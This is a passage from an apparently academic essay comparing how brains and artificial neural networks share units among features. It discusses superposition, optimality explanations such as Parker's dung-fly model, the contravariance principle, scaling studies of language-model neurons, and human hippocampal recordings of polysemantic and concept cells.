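Brains and networks also learn from the same world, and often from the same languages. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables, such as whether an elephant is present, generate the images a system receives. Each image contains only a few of the possible objects, so these variables are probably sparse. They probably also outnumber the neurons in the visual cortex and the units in a layer of a language model. Under certain conditions, a network that learns to classify such data represents the hidden variables along fixed directions. In one of their examples, the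 activity for an elephant plus the activity for a pink ball was close to the activity for a picture of both.

If this is right, the world is a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. It would explain why brains and networks represent similar features, and why sharing units between features does little harm in either. It might also explain a correlation between which pairs of features share units in brains and which do in networks, because toy networks tend to combine features that rarely occur together, and brains may do the same. In that case, the correlation should disappear among pairs that occur together equally often.

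The causal order is less clear for language. People wrote the text that language models learn from, so human brains had already divided the world into words before any model was trained. Some of the similarity between brains and language models could therefore come directly from brains rather than from a common cause.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a related idea about networks that learn different tasks. Networks trained on images and networks trained on text represent things in somewhat similar ways, and the hypothesis attributes this to images and text reflecting the same reality. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, expect much less similarity between such networks than between two networks that solve the same task.

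Sparse data cannot fully explain sharing. In the calculation with penalties, two rare features each got their own unit whenever adding units carried no penalty. The data affect how much harm sharing does, but whether sharing is worth that harm depends on each system's limits. A common world could therefore explain why brains and networks combine the same features, but not how much sharing each does.

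The effect of common data may also be hard to detect. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* shows that two systems can represent the same features and still look very different. If each system packs the features along its own random directions, a standard measure of similarity is roughly the number of units divided by the number of features. With 1,000 units and 10,000 features, the score is about 0.1, while identical systems would score 1. Low similarity between a brain recording and a network is therefore weak evidence against a common cause in the data.

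### How optimality explanations work

The idea that brains and networks solve the same problem relies on optimality explanation, which is common in biology. According to *Moving Beyond Causes* (Rice, 2013), an optimality model specifies the available strategies and a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as fitness or energy intake. It then calculates how much of that quantity each strategy yields, given the constraints and trade-offs. Showing that a strategy is the best available doesn't explain why a system uses it, so the model also needs a reason to expect the system to arrive at that strategy.

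One of Rice's examples is G. A. Parker's work on dung flies, which mate for 36 minutes on average. Longer mating fertilises more eggs, with diminishing returns, but takes time that the male could spend finding another female. Searching for a female and guarding her afterwards take 156 minutes on average. If a mating of *c* minutes fertilises *g*(*c*) eggs, the male's rate of success is

*g*(*c*)/(156 + *c*)

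Parker measured how *g* rises with *c* and calculated that this rate is highest at 41 minutes, fairly close to what the flies do.

Philosophers disagree about whether such explanations are causal. On a prominent view, a model explains an event only if it accurately represents some of its actual causes. Rice argues that many optimality models do not do this. Parker's model, for instance, assumes perfect inheritance and an infinite population, which removes the effects of chance. It shows that mating times should settle near 41 minutes, but it does not describe the sequence of events that led there.

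Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, makes a similar case for neuroscience. Her main example is efficient coding, which explains neurons' responses by showing that they convey information efficiently. Very different biological mechanisms can carry out the same computation, so describing one of them would not explain why the computation is so common. Brun, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, argues that many computational explanations, but not all, meet the same criteria as causal ones.

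If Rice and Chirimuuta are right, premise 3 could be true even though brains and networks have no cause in common. They would share a problem instead, and "common cause" would be a misleading name for it. Under either name, premise 3 still has to meet, for both systems, Rice's two conditions for a good optimality explanation.

An optimality model can explain sharing only if it gets the main constraints and trade-offs right and makes accurate assumptions about reaching the optimum. The constraints differ between brains and networks, because activity uses limited energy in a brain but usually isn't penalized in training. Reaching the optimum isn't guaranteed in either case, since training can leave two features on one unit by accident and evolution is constrained by inherited circuits. An optimality model could therefore explain sharing in networks but not in brains, or the reverse.

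### Why harder tasks leave fewer solutions

The strongest reason to expect brains and networks to converge is the *contravariance principle*, which Cao and Yamins (2021) set out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and so the more alike those systems are likely to be. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

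They admit that the principle is a tautology. It matters only if real tasks are hard enough, and whether they are is an empirical question. Their main evidence comes from vision. Networks trained only to label images, with no neural data, predicted the activity of neurons in several visual areas of monkeys. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers matched to the wrong brain area.

Cao and Yamins also describe when the principle would fail. If several good solutions are possible and evolution found one of them by accident, there is no reason to expect a network to find the same one. They expect different solutions where the constraints differ, and they give limits on energy use as one such difference between brains and networks.

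Yamins and Nayebi have since turned part of the principle into theorems. Suppose two networks solve the same task, and a linear map converts the activity of one into that of the other at two successive layers. If the task requires at least *k* units whose nonlinear step makes a difference, and the earlier layer of the first network has *d* units, then at least a fraction *k*/*d* of that layer's units have an exact counterpart in the second network, up to scale. If the task needs 300 such units, the guarantee covers 75% of a layer of 400 but only 10% of a layer of 3,000.

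A second theorem shows that minimal networks, roughly those with no redundant units, are usually similar at the earlier layers if they are similar at the last one. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains or large networks are minimal, but they speculate that evolution favoured minimal brains because these save energy.

Here, unlike in the common-cause argument, scarcity makes systems similar by removing spare units, whether or not the remaining units serve several features. The theorems are still relevant to sharing, because an exact counterpart has the same responses. If a unit in one network responds to both cats and cars, its counterpart should too.

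Such precise matching is unlikely where several arrangements are equally good. In Elhage and colleagues' model, five equally important features in two dimensions form a pentagon, and they can be arranged around it in 12 different orders. All 12 have the same loss if the features are equally common and independent. So a hard limit on dimensions can lead two networks to share dimensions in the same way but place different features next to each other. Real features are not equally common or independent, which probably rules out many of these ties.

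### Efficiency stories told after the fact

In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who treated every trait as an adaptation and, when one explanation failed, thought of another. Their best-known example was a cathedral in Venice whose dome rests on arches. The spaces between the arches hold mosaics that fit them perfectly, but the spaces are a by-product of putting a dome on arches.

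The objection applies to both brains and networks. Someone can say that an area serving many tasks saves tissue, and that an area serving one task saves wiring or prevents interference. If any finding would count as efficient, the claim that brains are efficient doesn't explain why we find one arrangement and not another. Olson and Arroyo-Santos, in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)*, similarly contrast solid explanations by adaptation with "just-so stories" that rest on very little evidence.

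One way to answer the objection is to make a weaker claim. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* points out that biologists usually claim only that an optimality model describes the part selection played in shaping a trait, and seldom that selection was the only important influence. The similar claim about sharing would be that scarcity favours shared units, even if accidents and inheritance matter too.

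An efficiency explanation should also predict what happens when the resource changes, so that we can check whether scarcity matters at all. For dung flies, the best mating time of 41 minutes follows if a mating of *c* minutes fertilises a share 1 − e^(−0.0635*c*) of the eggs, a curve chosen here for illustration. If searching and guarding took twice as long, the best mating time would rise to about 50 minutes, and if they took half as long, it would fall to about 33. Biologists could test this by comparing places where females are scarce with places where they are plentiful.

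Cao and Yamins think that artificial networks make this kind of test easier. We can retrain a network under a different constraint, which we can't do with evolution. Researchers still have to decide in advance which resources count, because anyone who can choose between saving tissue, wiring and spikes after seeing the result can explain any outcome.

### Four hypothetical cases

The readings lead to different predictions about what would happen if a resource changed. The table gives the prediction of each one taken alone.

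| What brains and networks have in common | Brain with unlimited energy | Network of unlimited width | Network whose training loss charges for activity | Brain area with idle neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared history | Sharing stays | Sharing stays | Sharing stays | Sharing stays |
| A shortage of any resource | Sharing declines | Sharing ends | Sharing increases | Little sharing |
| The same optimisation problem | Depends on whether the brain can add neurons | Sharing ends, apart from accidents | Sharing declines | Shared functions separate |
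| The same sparse data | Sharing stays | Sharing stays | Sharing stays | Sharing stays |

The table has no row for shared equations because they always predict that features overlap if a system represents more features than it has dimensions. To predict how many features the system will represent, we would need to add a claim about what it optimises.

Giving brains unlimited energy would be a fair test of whether energy shortage explains neural reuse only if the supply lasted for many generations. If energy were the only limit, the brain could grow new neurons and give each function its own. But extra energy would not make the skull larger or the wiring shorter. If the number of neurons stayed the same, the brain would become more like an ordinary artificial network, which has a fixed number of units and no energy limit on their activity. It would then be worth representing a larger number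 of rare features, and neurons could be shared more. So if sharing increased after the energy limit disappeared, that would be evidence against explaining reuse by a simple shortage of energy, but not against the view that brains and networks solve the same problem.

A general shortage and a shared optimisation problem lead to the same prediction for a network of unlimited width, so this case cannot distinguish them. It does count against sparse data as a sufficient cause, because widening the network leaves the data just as sparse. Stevinson and colleagues found a modest version of this case in small classifiers, whose feature directions became perpendicular once there were enough dimensions. Units that combine variables for a computation should remain mixed at any width.

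Penalizing activity distinguishes the two explanations better. If any shortage led to sharing, adding another shortage should increase sharing. The calculation with penalties predicts less sharing, and the activity penalty in Elhage and colleagues' toy models removed superposition.

Here, an idle neuron is one that is alive and uses energy at rest, but that no stimulus or task makes fire. A neuron that is silent at the moment may simply represent something rare, so it isn't necessarily idle. The brain already spends energy maintaining idle neurons, so giving one of them a function that now shares a neuron with another function would require little extra energy beyond what the new connections use.

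If functions kept sharing neurons for a long time while nearby neurons were idle, a shortage of neurons would be a poor explanation. The sharing would more likely be inherited, accidental or useful for computation. Such cases may be rare, since natural selection would tend to remove idle neurons because they use energy, unless they serve as a reserve for learning or for recovery from injury.

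## How sharing varies with capacity, sparsity and demand

Researchers cannot remove a brain's energy limit, but they can compare networks of different sizes, brain regions with different numbers of neurons, and tasks that overlap to different degrees. If scarcity explains sharing, sharing should increase when there are fewer units, when features are rarer, when features matter about equally, and when the features that share a unit seldom occur together.

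Each prediction assumes that everything else stays the same, which is easy to arrange in a toy model but difficult elsewhere. A larger language model, for example, probably represents more features as well as having more units.

| Sharing should rise when | Evidence from artificial networks | Evidence from brains |
|---|---|---|
| There are fewer units | Mostly holds in toy models. In larger language models, some units get cleaner but the typical unit does not | Mixing does not follow the ratio of neurons to inputs |
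| Features are rarer | Holds in toy models. Units for specialised text become more common in larger language models | Smell and vision fit, but they differ in many other ways |
| Features matter about equally | Holds in toy models, though training settings can outweigh it | Indirect: the centre of gaze gets far more neurons than the edges |
| Sharers seldom occur together | Holds when units are short. Some networks with separate tasks specialise instead | Some hippocampal neurons prefer unusually dissimilar words |

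### Networks of different widths

Jermyn and others found that adding neurons to each layer of a toy model reduced polysemanticity but required more computation, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of ways to explain networks.

Extra units do not always end the mixing. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares tiny networks that classify points by their coordinates, *x* and *y*. With four units in the first layer, a person can set the weights by hand so that each unit detects one property, such as *x* > 0. With three, each unit in the hand-built network responds to both coordinates. After training, however, two of the four units in the larger network mixed the coordinates, compared with only one of the three in the smaller network. These are single examples, but like incidental polysemanticity, they suggest that units can stay mixed without a shortage of units.

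In language models, one result seems to contradict the first prediction. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) scored 1,000 random neurons in each of six models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and found that neurons were less monosemantic in the larger models. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through pairs of models from different families, and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. Neurons matched this way are called Rosetta neurons.

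As the models grew from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, the number of matches rose roughly in proportion to the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At those rates, 50 times as many neurons give 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls by a factor of 3 to 7. Image models showed a similar pattern. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

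The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the others did not. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured how narrowly a neuron's output favours particular tokens. For image models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron showed a single feature. Both measures are rough, and Dravid and colleagues suggest reading them only as relative trends. A random sample from a larger model contains a smaller share of the selective neurons, which may be why the earlier study found less monosemanticity.

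Dravid and colleagues explain the split with a budget, much as Scherlis and colleagues do. In their model, the importance of the feature with rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*^β, where β is above 1. Its isolation, *s*ᵣ, is the strength of that feature in its best neuron relative to everything else mixed into the same neuron. Isolation has diminishing returns, and the total available is proportional to the number of neurons, *N*. The best allocation is

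*s*ᵣ = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 for features ranked above *r*₀, and 0 for the rest

where *r*₀ grows in proportion to *N*^(1/β). If β is 1.67, doubling the number of neurons gives about 50% more features some isolation and roughly doubles the isolation of the most important one. All the others stay mixed.

The model assumes that the number of represented features grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so features still outnumber neurons in wider networks. This is plausible for language, but nobody has checked it by counting features. These results are compatible with the first prediction but do not test it, since a test would need the same features at every width.

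Comparing layers within one network raises the same difficulty. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two successive stages of an image classifier. The median unit in the later stage was more polysemantic than three quarters of the units in the earlier one. In the ResNet-50 design, the later stage has twice as many channels, so its units should be less polysemantic if only the number of units mattered. But later layers represent whole objects and their parts, which may far outnumber the textures represented in earlier layers.

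### Bottlenecks and expansions in the brain

Some pathways in the brain compress signals into fewer neurons, and others spread them over many more. If sharing followed the ratio of units to inputs, the neurons that receive compressed signals should be the most polysemantic. The figures below are rough textbook estimates for humans.

| Pathway | Inputs | Units | Units per input |
|---|---|---|---|
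| Light receptors to the optic nerve, one eye | 100 million receptors | 1 million fibres | 0.01 |
| Odorants to types of smell receptor | Many thousands of odorants | 400 types | Well below 0.1 |
| Thalamus to primary visual cortex, one hemisphere | 1 million cells | 140 million neurons | 140 |
| Mossy fibres to granule cells in the cerebellum | 200 million fibres | 50 billion cells | 250 |

The optic nerve has the most severe measured compression, yet its neurons are among the easiest to interpret. Many of them compare the light in one small patch of the image with the light around it, and they do not usually combine unrelated patches. The theory of superposition can explain this, because every patch always has some brightness, so these features are not sparse. Neighbouring patches also tend to look alike, so the retina can summarise them, and away from the centre of gaze it discards fine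 detail. This resembles the toy models, in which networks drop the less important features when all features are always present.

Smell fits the idea of superposition better. Each sensory neuron in the nose generally uses one type of receptor, so its millions of neurons provide only about 400 different readings. One receptor type responds to several odorants, and one odorant activates several types. Only a few of the possible odorants are present at any time. According to the theory used in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, the number of readings needed to recover *k* features out of *n* grows roughly as

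*k* ln(*n*/*k*)

For 10,000 odorants, this is about 124 when 20 are present and 460 when 100 are. Ignoring constant factors, 400 receptor types could be enough for mixtures of a few dozen odorants. But a receptor may respond to several odorants simply because their molecules have similar shapes. If so, its broad tuning comes from chemistry, and the odorants that share the receptor are related.

In the pathways that expand, individual units still combine variables, even though there are more units. A neuron in the primary visual cortex typically prefers edges with a certain orientation at a certain position. In the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, a granule cell has only about four inputs. If half the incoming fibres carry touch, half carry movement commands, and each granule cell is connected to four at random, 87.5% of the cells receive both kinds.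 Theorists have long thought that this mixing makes similar situations easier to tell apart, which is the flexibility explanation from earlier.

Mixed neurons are common where units are plentiful, and neurons with fairly simple preferences make up one of the brain's narrowest channels, so the ratio of units to inputs is a poor guide to mixed selectivity. The ratio might still predict superposition, but that depends on how many features each region represents, which a count of input neurons does not show.

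### Rare features and unequal importance

The contrast between smell and vision supports the second prediction, since odorants are rare and brightness is always present. The support is weak, though, because the two senses differ in many other ways. Language models allow a closer test, because some kinds of text are much rarer than others.

Dravid and colleagues sorted the passages that most strongly activated Rosetta neurons by type of text. In larger Pythia models, a larger share of these passages came from code and mathematics, relative to how often such text appeared, and a smaller share came from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. Dravid and colleagues think that common features get clean neurons first, and that rarer features get them as models gain neurons.

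They also used the activity of a single Rosetta neuron that responded to JavaScript to pick JavaScript functions out of a mixed collection, with an accuracy of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neuron without a match that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, probably because it responded to web code more generally. The example shows how specialised a unit for a rare domain can be in a model with 6.9 billion weights, but not what happened to the same feature in the smaller models.

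A feature's rarity and importance are hard to separate in real data. Researchers can set the two independently in toy models, but in a language model, a feature that becomes rarer usually becomes less important too, so dropping it increases the loss less.

In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, all the features took part in superposition, whatever their frequency. The most frequent ones tended to have vectors that were longer than 1 and nearly perpendicular, while the rarer ones had shorter vectors that overlapped more. In a layer of *m* dimensions, up to about *m*²/2 features could have these long, nearly perpendicular vectors, or 5,000 in a layer of 100 dimensions.

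Their results also weaken the third prediction, since the right setting of weight decay made the model keep nearly all its features even when their frequencies were very unequal. The frequency of real tokens falls roughly in inverse proportion to their rank, so the 10,000th most common token is about one ten-thousandth as common as the first, yet language models still represent tokens with overlapping directions. Equal importance may make sharing more likely, but it does not seem to be necessary for it.

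The brain evidence for the third prediction is mostly indirect. The centre of gaze takes up a much larger share of the optic nerve than its area would suggest, roughly as the most important features take up more of a network that is short of capacity. Face cells may also be a case of an important feature with its own neurons. But nobody has measured how valuable each feature is to an animal independently of how many neurons represent it, so these examples illustrate the prediction but are weak tests of it.

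### Features that seldom occur together

The fourth prediction concerns pairs of features. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked it out in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* by extending the theorem of Whittington and colleagues, which covered only independent variables.

Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of two variables plus a baseline that keeps it from going negative. The variables are uncorrelated, average zero and range from −1 to 1. If both can be −1 at once, the baseline has to be 2, which adds 4 to the average squared activity, the measure of energy use here. Two neurons with one variable each would need baselines of 1, adding 2 in total, so separate neurons use less energy. If the variables are still uncorrelated but their sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 1, which adds 1, so mixing uses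 less energy.

The best code depends on whether the variables reach their extremes together. If every combination of extreme values occurs, the best code gives each neuron one variable, even if the variables are correlated. Removing a single data point from the corner of a data set can be enough to make the best code mix variables within a neuron.

Dorrell and colleagues tested this by training networks on images with one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When all combinations of region and position occurred equally often, units specialised in one answer or the other. Removing the corner combinations made units mix the two, and removing more of them increased the mixing. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not have this effect.

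The theory again assumes spare neurons, so a shortage of them cannot explain mixing. A penalty on activity can by itself favour shared neurons when the variables constrain each other. It never did so in the earlier two-feature calculation, where the features were independent.

Dorrell and colleagues apply the theory to the regularly spaced firing patterns of grid cells. Rewards distorted these patterns in some experiments but not in others. According to the theory, the difference depends on whether the animal's position and the reward varied independently over their full ranges. This explanation fits recordings that already existed, so a new experiment that varied only that factor would be a stronger test.

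Some networks specialise even when their features never coincide. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that networks trained on data from 50 clusters developed neurons that specialised in a single cluster. If each data point belongs to one cluster, sharing neurons between clusters should cause little interference. But the neurons had to compute something from each input as well as store its cluster, and a neuron shared by two clusters would have to suit the calculation for both.

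### Networks that learn several tasks

Older experiments with several tasks suggest the same. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained single recurrent networks on 20 tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals, which involved memory, decisions, categories and holding back a response. After training, the units formed clusters that specialised in particular processes, and tasks that needed the same process could use the same cluster.

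Sharing units between tasks that have a process in common is closer to Anderson's idea of reuse than to superposition. When the networks instead learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, their units' mix of task preferences resembled that of neurons recorded in prefrontal cortex. The order of learning therefore affected how a network divided its units, even though the tasks were the same.

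Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers to recognise both faces and objects. The networks largely separated into one system for each task, although nothing in their design required this. The researchers found the same tendency to varying degrees for other categories, and suggested that brains may have specialised areas for similar reasons.

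Neither experiment tested scarcity, and both predate most of the work on superposition. Faces and objects mostly appeared on separate occasions during training, so the two tasks could have shared units with little interference, but the network still separated them. One likely reason is that recognising a face depends on small differences between faces, so the useful features differ from those for telling a chair from a dog. Another is that the network had enough units to keep the tasks separate. Testing narrower versions of the same network would help to distinguish these reasons. If the separation depends on width, faces and objects should share more units as the layers shrink.

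More recent studies tend to vary one condition at a time. Dravid and colleagues varied size, but the overlap between kinds of text stayed the same. Dorrell and colleagues varied how variables occurred together, in networks that always had spare units. An experiment that varied both width and task overlap could show whether sharing depends on both, as the calculations in this report imply.

### Words in the human hippocampus

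The most direct recent evidence for polysemantic neurons in people comes from the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is essential for memory. Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, summarise a preprint by a larger team that recorded 498 neurons in 15 epilepsy patients while they listened to six stories from a radio programme (7,346 words in 47 minutes). The patients' doctors had implanted electrodes to find where their seizures began.

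For each neuron, the team built a model that predicted its response to a noun from 100 numbers, derived from the language model GPT-2's representation of the noun in context. Many words could be decoded exactly from the recorded activity, and most others approximately. As the team included more neurons, the distances between neural patterns matched the distances in meaning more closely. This suggests that many neurons each carry part of the information about a word.

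To find out what kinds of words went together, the team sorted the neurons' tuning into 13 modules, each a weighted combination of neurons. They then compared the average distance in meaning between a module's top words with the average distance between randomly chosen words.

| Top words of the module | Number of modules |
|---|---|
| More alike than chance | 1 |
| No different from chance | 8 |
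| Less alike than chance | 4 |

If every neuron represented one concept, we would expect most modules to be in the first row. The single module there might be due to chance. If each test had a 2.5% chance of a false result in each direction, and the tests were independent, at least one module would seem clustered by chance 28% of the time, but four would seem dispersed only about 0.02% of the time. The tests are probably not independent, because the modules come from the same neurons, but the dispersion is still unlikely to be a fluke. Single neurons showed a similar tendency, whether the team used each neuron's top 10 nouns or its top 100.

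The fourth prediction leads us to expect dispersion, because words with very different meanings probably seldom occur together. Yan and Hayden argue that this lets the hippocampus put them on the same neurons with little risk of confusion. The modules resemble the toy networks in this respect, since those networks paired features that rarely occurred together. A more direct test would measure how often the words occurred together in the stories, but the team compared their meanings instead.

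The preprint does not show that the hippocampus is in superposition. It neither counts the features each neuron represents nor shows that the population represents more features than it has dimensions. The number of available neurons did not change, so the recordings cannot show whether a shortage caused the sharing. The 498 recorded neurons, about 33 per patient, are a tiny sample of the millions in the hippocampus.

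The neurons also responded to a wide range of words, with an average score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 means an equal response to every word. This doesn't rule out superposition, which depends on features being rare, not on neurons being quiet. It does make the energy explanation less plausible, since the energy used by spikes should favour sparse activity. Some of the breadth may be noise, because a new word arrived about every 0.38 seconds and a neuron that fires twice a second would produce less than one spike per word. The neurons did convey more information per word than simulated neurons that each represented one concept.

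The method of estimating tuning causes a subtler problem. The model bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the 100 numbers, so it gives each neuron a single preferred direction in GPT-2's space of meanings. Words far along that direction may share a property even if they look unrelated to us, like the two situations that raise a physical system's entropy. The team got the same results with a model that used fewer of the numbers, but that model also relied on a weighted sum. Researchers would avoid the problem if they recorded responses to many unrelated words and repeated each word often enough to measure its response without a language model.

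Tuning also changed with context, and in all 15 patients it differed more between stories than within a story. The best model let the preceding words change how a neuron responded to the next one, and about a quarter of the recorded neurons showed reliable tuning only in this model. This context-dependent tuning is nonlinear mixed selectivity, which can be useful even when neurons are plentiful. The arrangement of words across the population was partly stable, with an average correlation of 0.21 between stories, compared with about zero for mismatched words.

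Baylor College of Medicine's *Scientists discover how the brain represents meaning across different languages* describes a similar result in people who speak English and Spanish. Individual neurons' activity differed between the languages, but the pattern of relationships across the population was the same. The study had only four participants, all with epilepsy.

### Concept cells and separate contexts

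Other recordings from the same part of the brain suggest much less sharing. Concept cells are neurons that respond to one particular person or thing in many different pictures. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in the hippocampus and nearby areas of 16 patients. On each trial, a patient saw a question such as "Bigger?" (the context), then two pictures (the content), and chose the picture that fitted the question.

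Of the 597 neurons that responded differently to different pictures, 524 showed no overall effect of the question. Another group responded to the question whatever the picture was. Only 50 neurons, or 1.6% of all those recorded, responded to specific combinations of picture and question. Bausch and colleagues conclude that largely separate populations represent content and context, and that this helps people apply what they know about one to the other.

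The separation was not complete. In total, 200 neurons showed an effect of the question. Of all the neurons, 73 responded to both content and context, about twice the 38 or so expected if the two were distributed across neurons independently. The brain therefore does not seem to avoid putting both on the same neuron, even though most of the neurons involved responded to only one.

The experiment is also unlikely to detect a neuron's unrelated preferences. Each session used four pictures, chosen because they had already produced selective responses, which favours neurons that appear to have one meaning. Suppose a neuron responds to 1% of the things a person knows, including the subject of one of the four pictures. The chance that it also responds to any of the other three is only about 3%, so about 97% of such neurons would look like concept cells.

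However, there is some evidence that concept cells are more than an artefact of the method. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026), patients learned a story about specific concepts while the team recorded from 1,433 neurons. The neurons that represented those concepts became active again during deep sleep afterwards. A neuron's preferred concept therefore seems to matter for memory.

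Yan and Hayden think concept cells and polysemantic neurons lie on a continuum, with a few isolated pictures favouring dedicated neurons and thousands of words in quick succession favouring sharing. This prediction about demand matches the toy models, in which networks share more when they have to represent more rare features. But the two research groups used different patients, stimuli and statistical tests, so the comparison doesn't show that demand is responsible. Researchers could record the same neurons while a patient looks at a few pictures and then listens to stories about the same things. If demand controls sharing, the neurons should keep their narrow preferences during the pictures and take on unrelated ones during the stories. If the difference comes from the choice of stimuli, a wide enough set of pictures should reveal unrelated preferences too.

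### Single neurons and directions

If features lie along directions that involve many units, those directions should be easier to interpret than the individual units. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested this in a network and in brains with the same method. They found directions by grouping similar patterns of activity and taking the centre of each group. For each unit or direction, they then took the five images that activated it most strongly and measured how similar those images were to one another.

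In an early 256-unit layer of an image classifier, the directions researchers found were easier to interpret than the units, whether they looked for 128, 256 or 512 directions. Finding 512 equally interpretable directions in 256 dimensions is what we would expect from superposition, although some may represent nearly the same thing.

Klindt and colleagues found the same advantage in two sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area that helps recognise objects. One set had 449 recording sites and 1,379 images, and the other had 159 neurons and 2,100 images of faces. An earlier analysis of the second set emphasised that single neurons follow separate, meaningful properties of a face. Klindt and colleagues agree that some do, but found that combinations of neurons matched such properties even better.

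Even in networks with random weights, which had not learned to store any features, directions were easier to interpret than units. The gap in trained networks may therefore come partly from the images and from the way the method groups them. Even a real advantage for directions would not establish superposition, as the rotated code for French and dogs shows.

Klindt and colleagues also analyzed brain scans of eight people who looked at thousands of natural images. Directions in the scan data matched better across people than individual recording points did, and they were more stable from one session to the next. But each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so it would look mixed even if each neuron had a single meaning.
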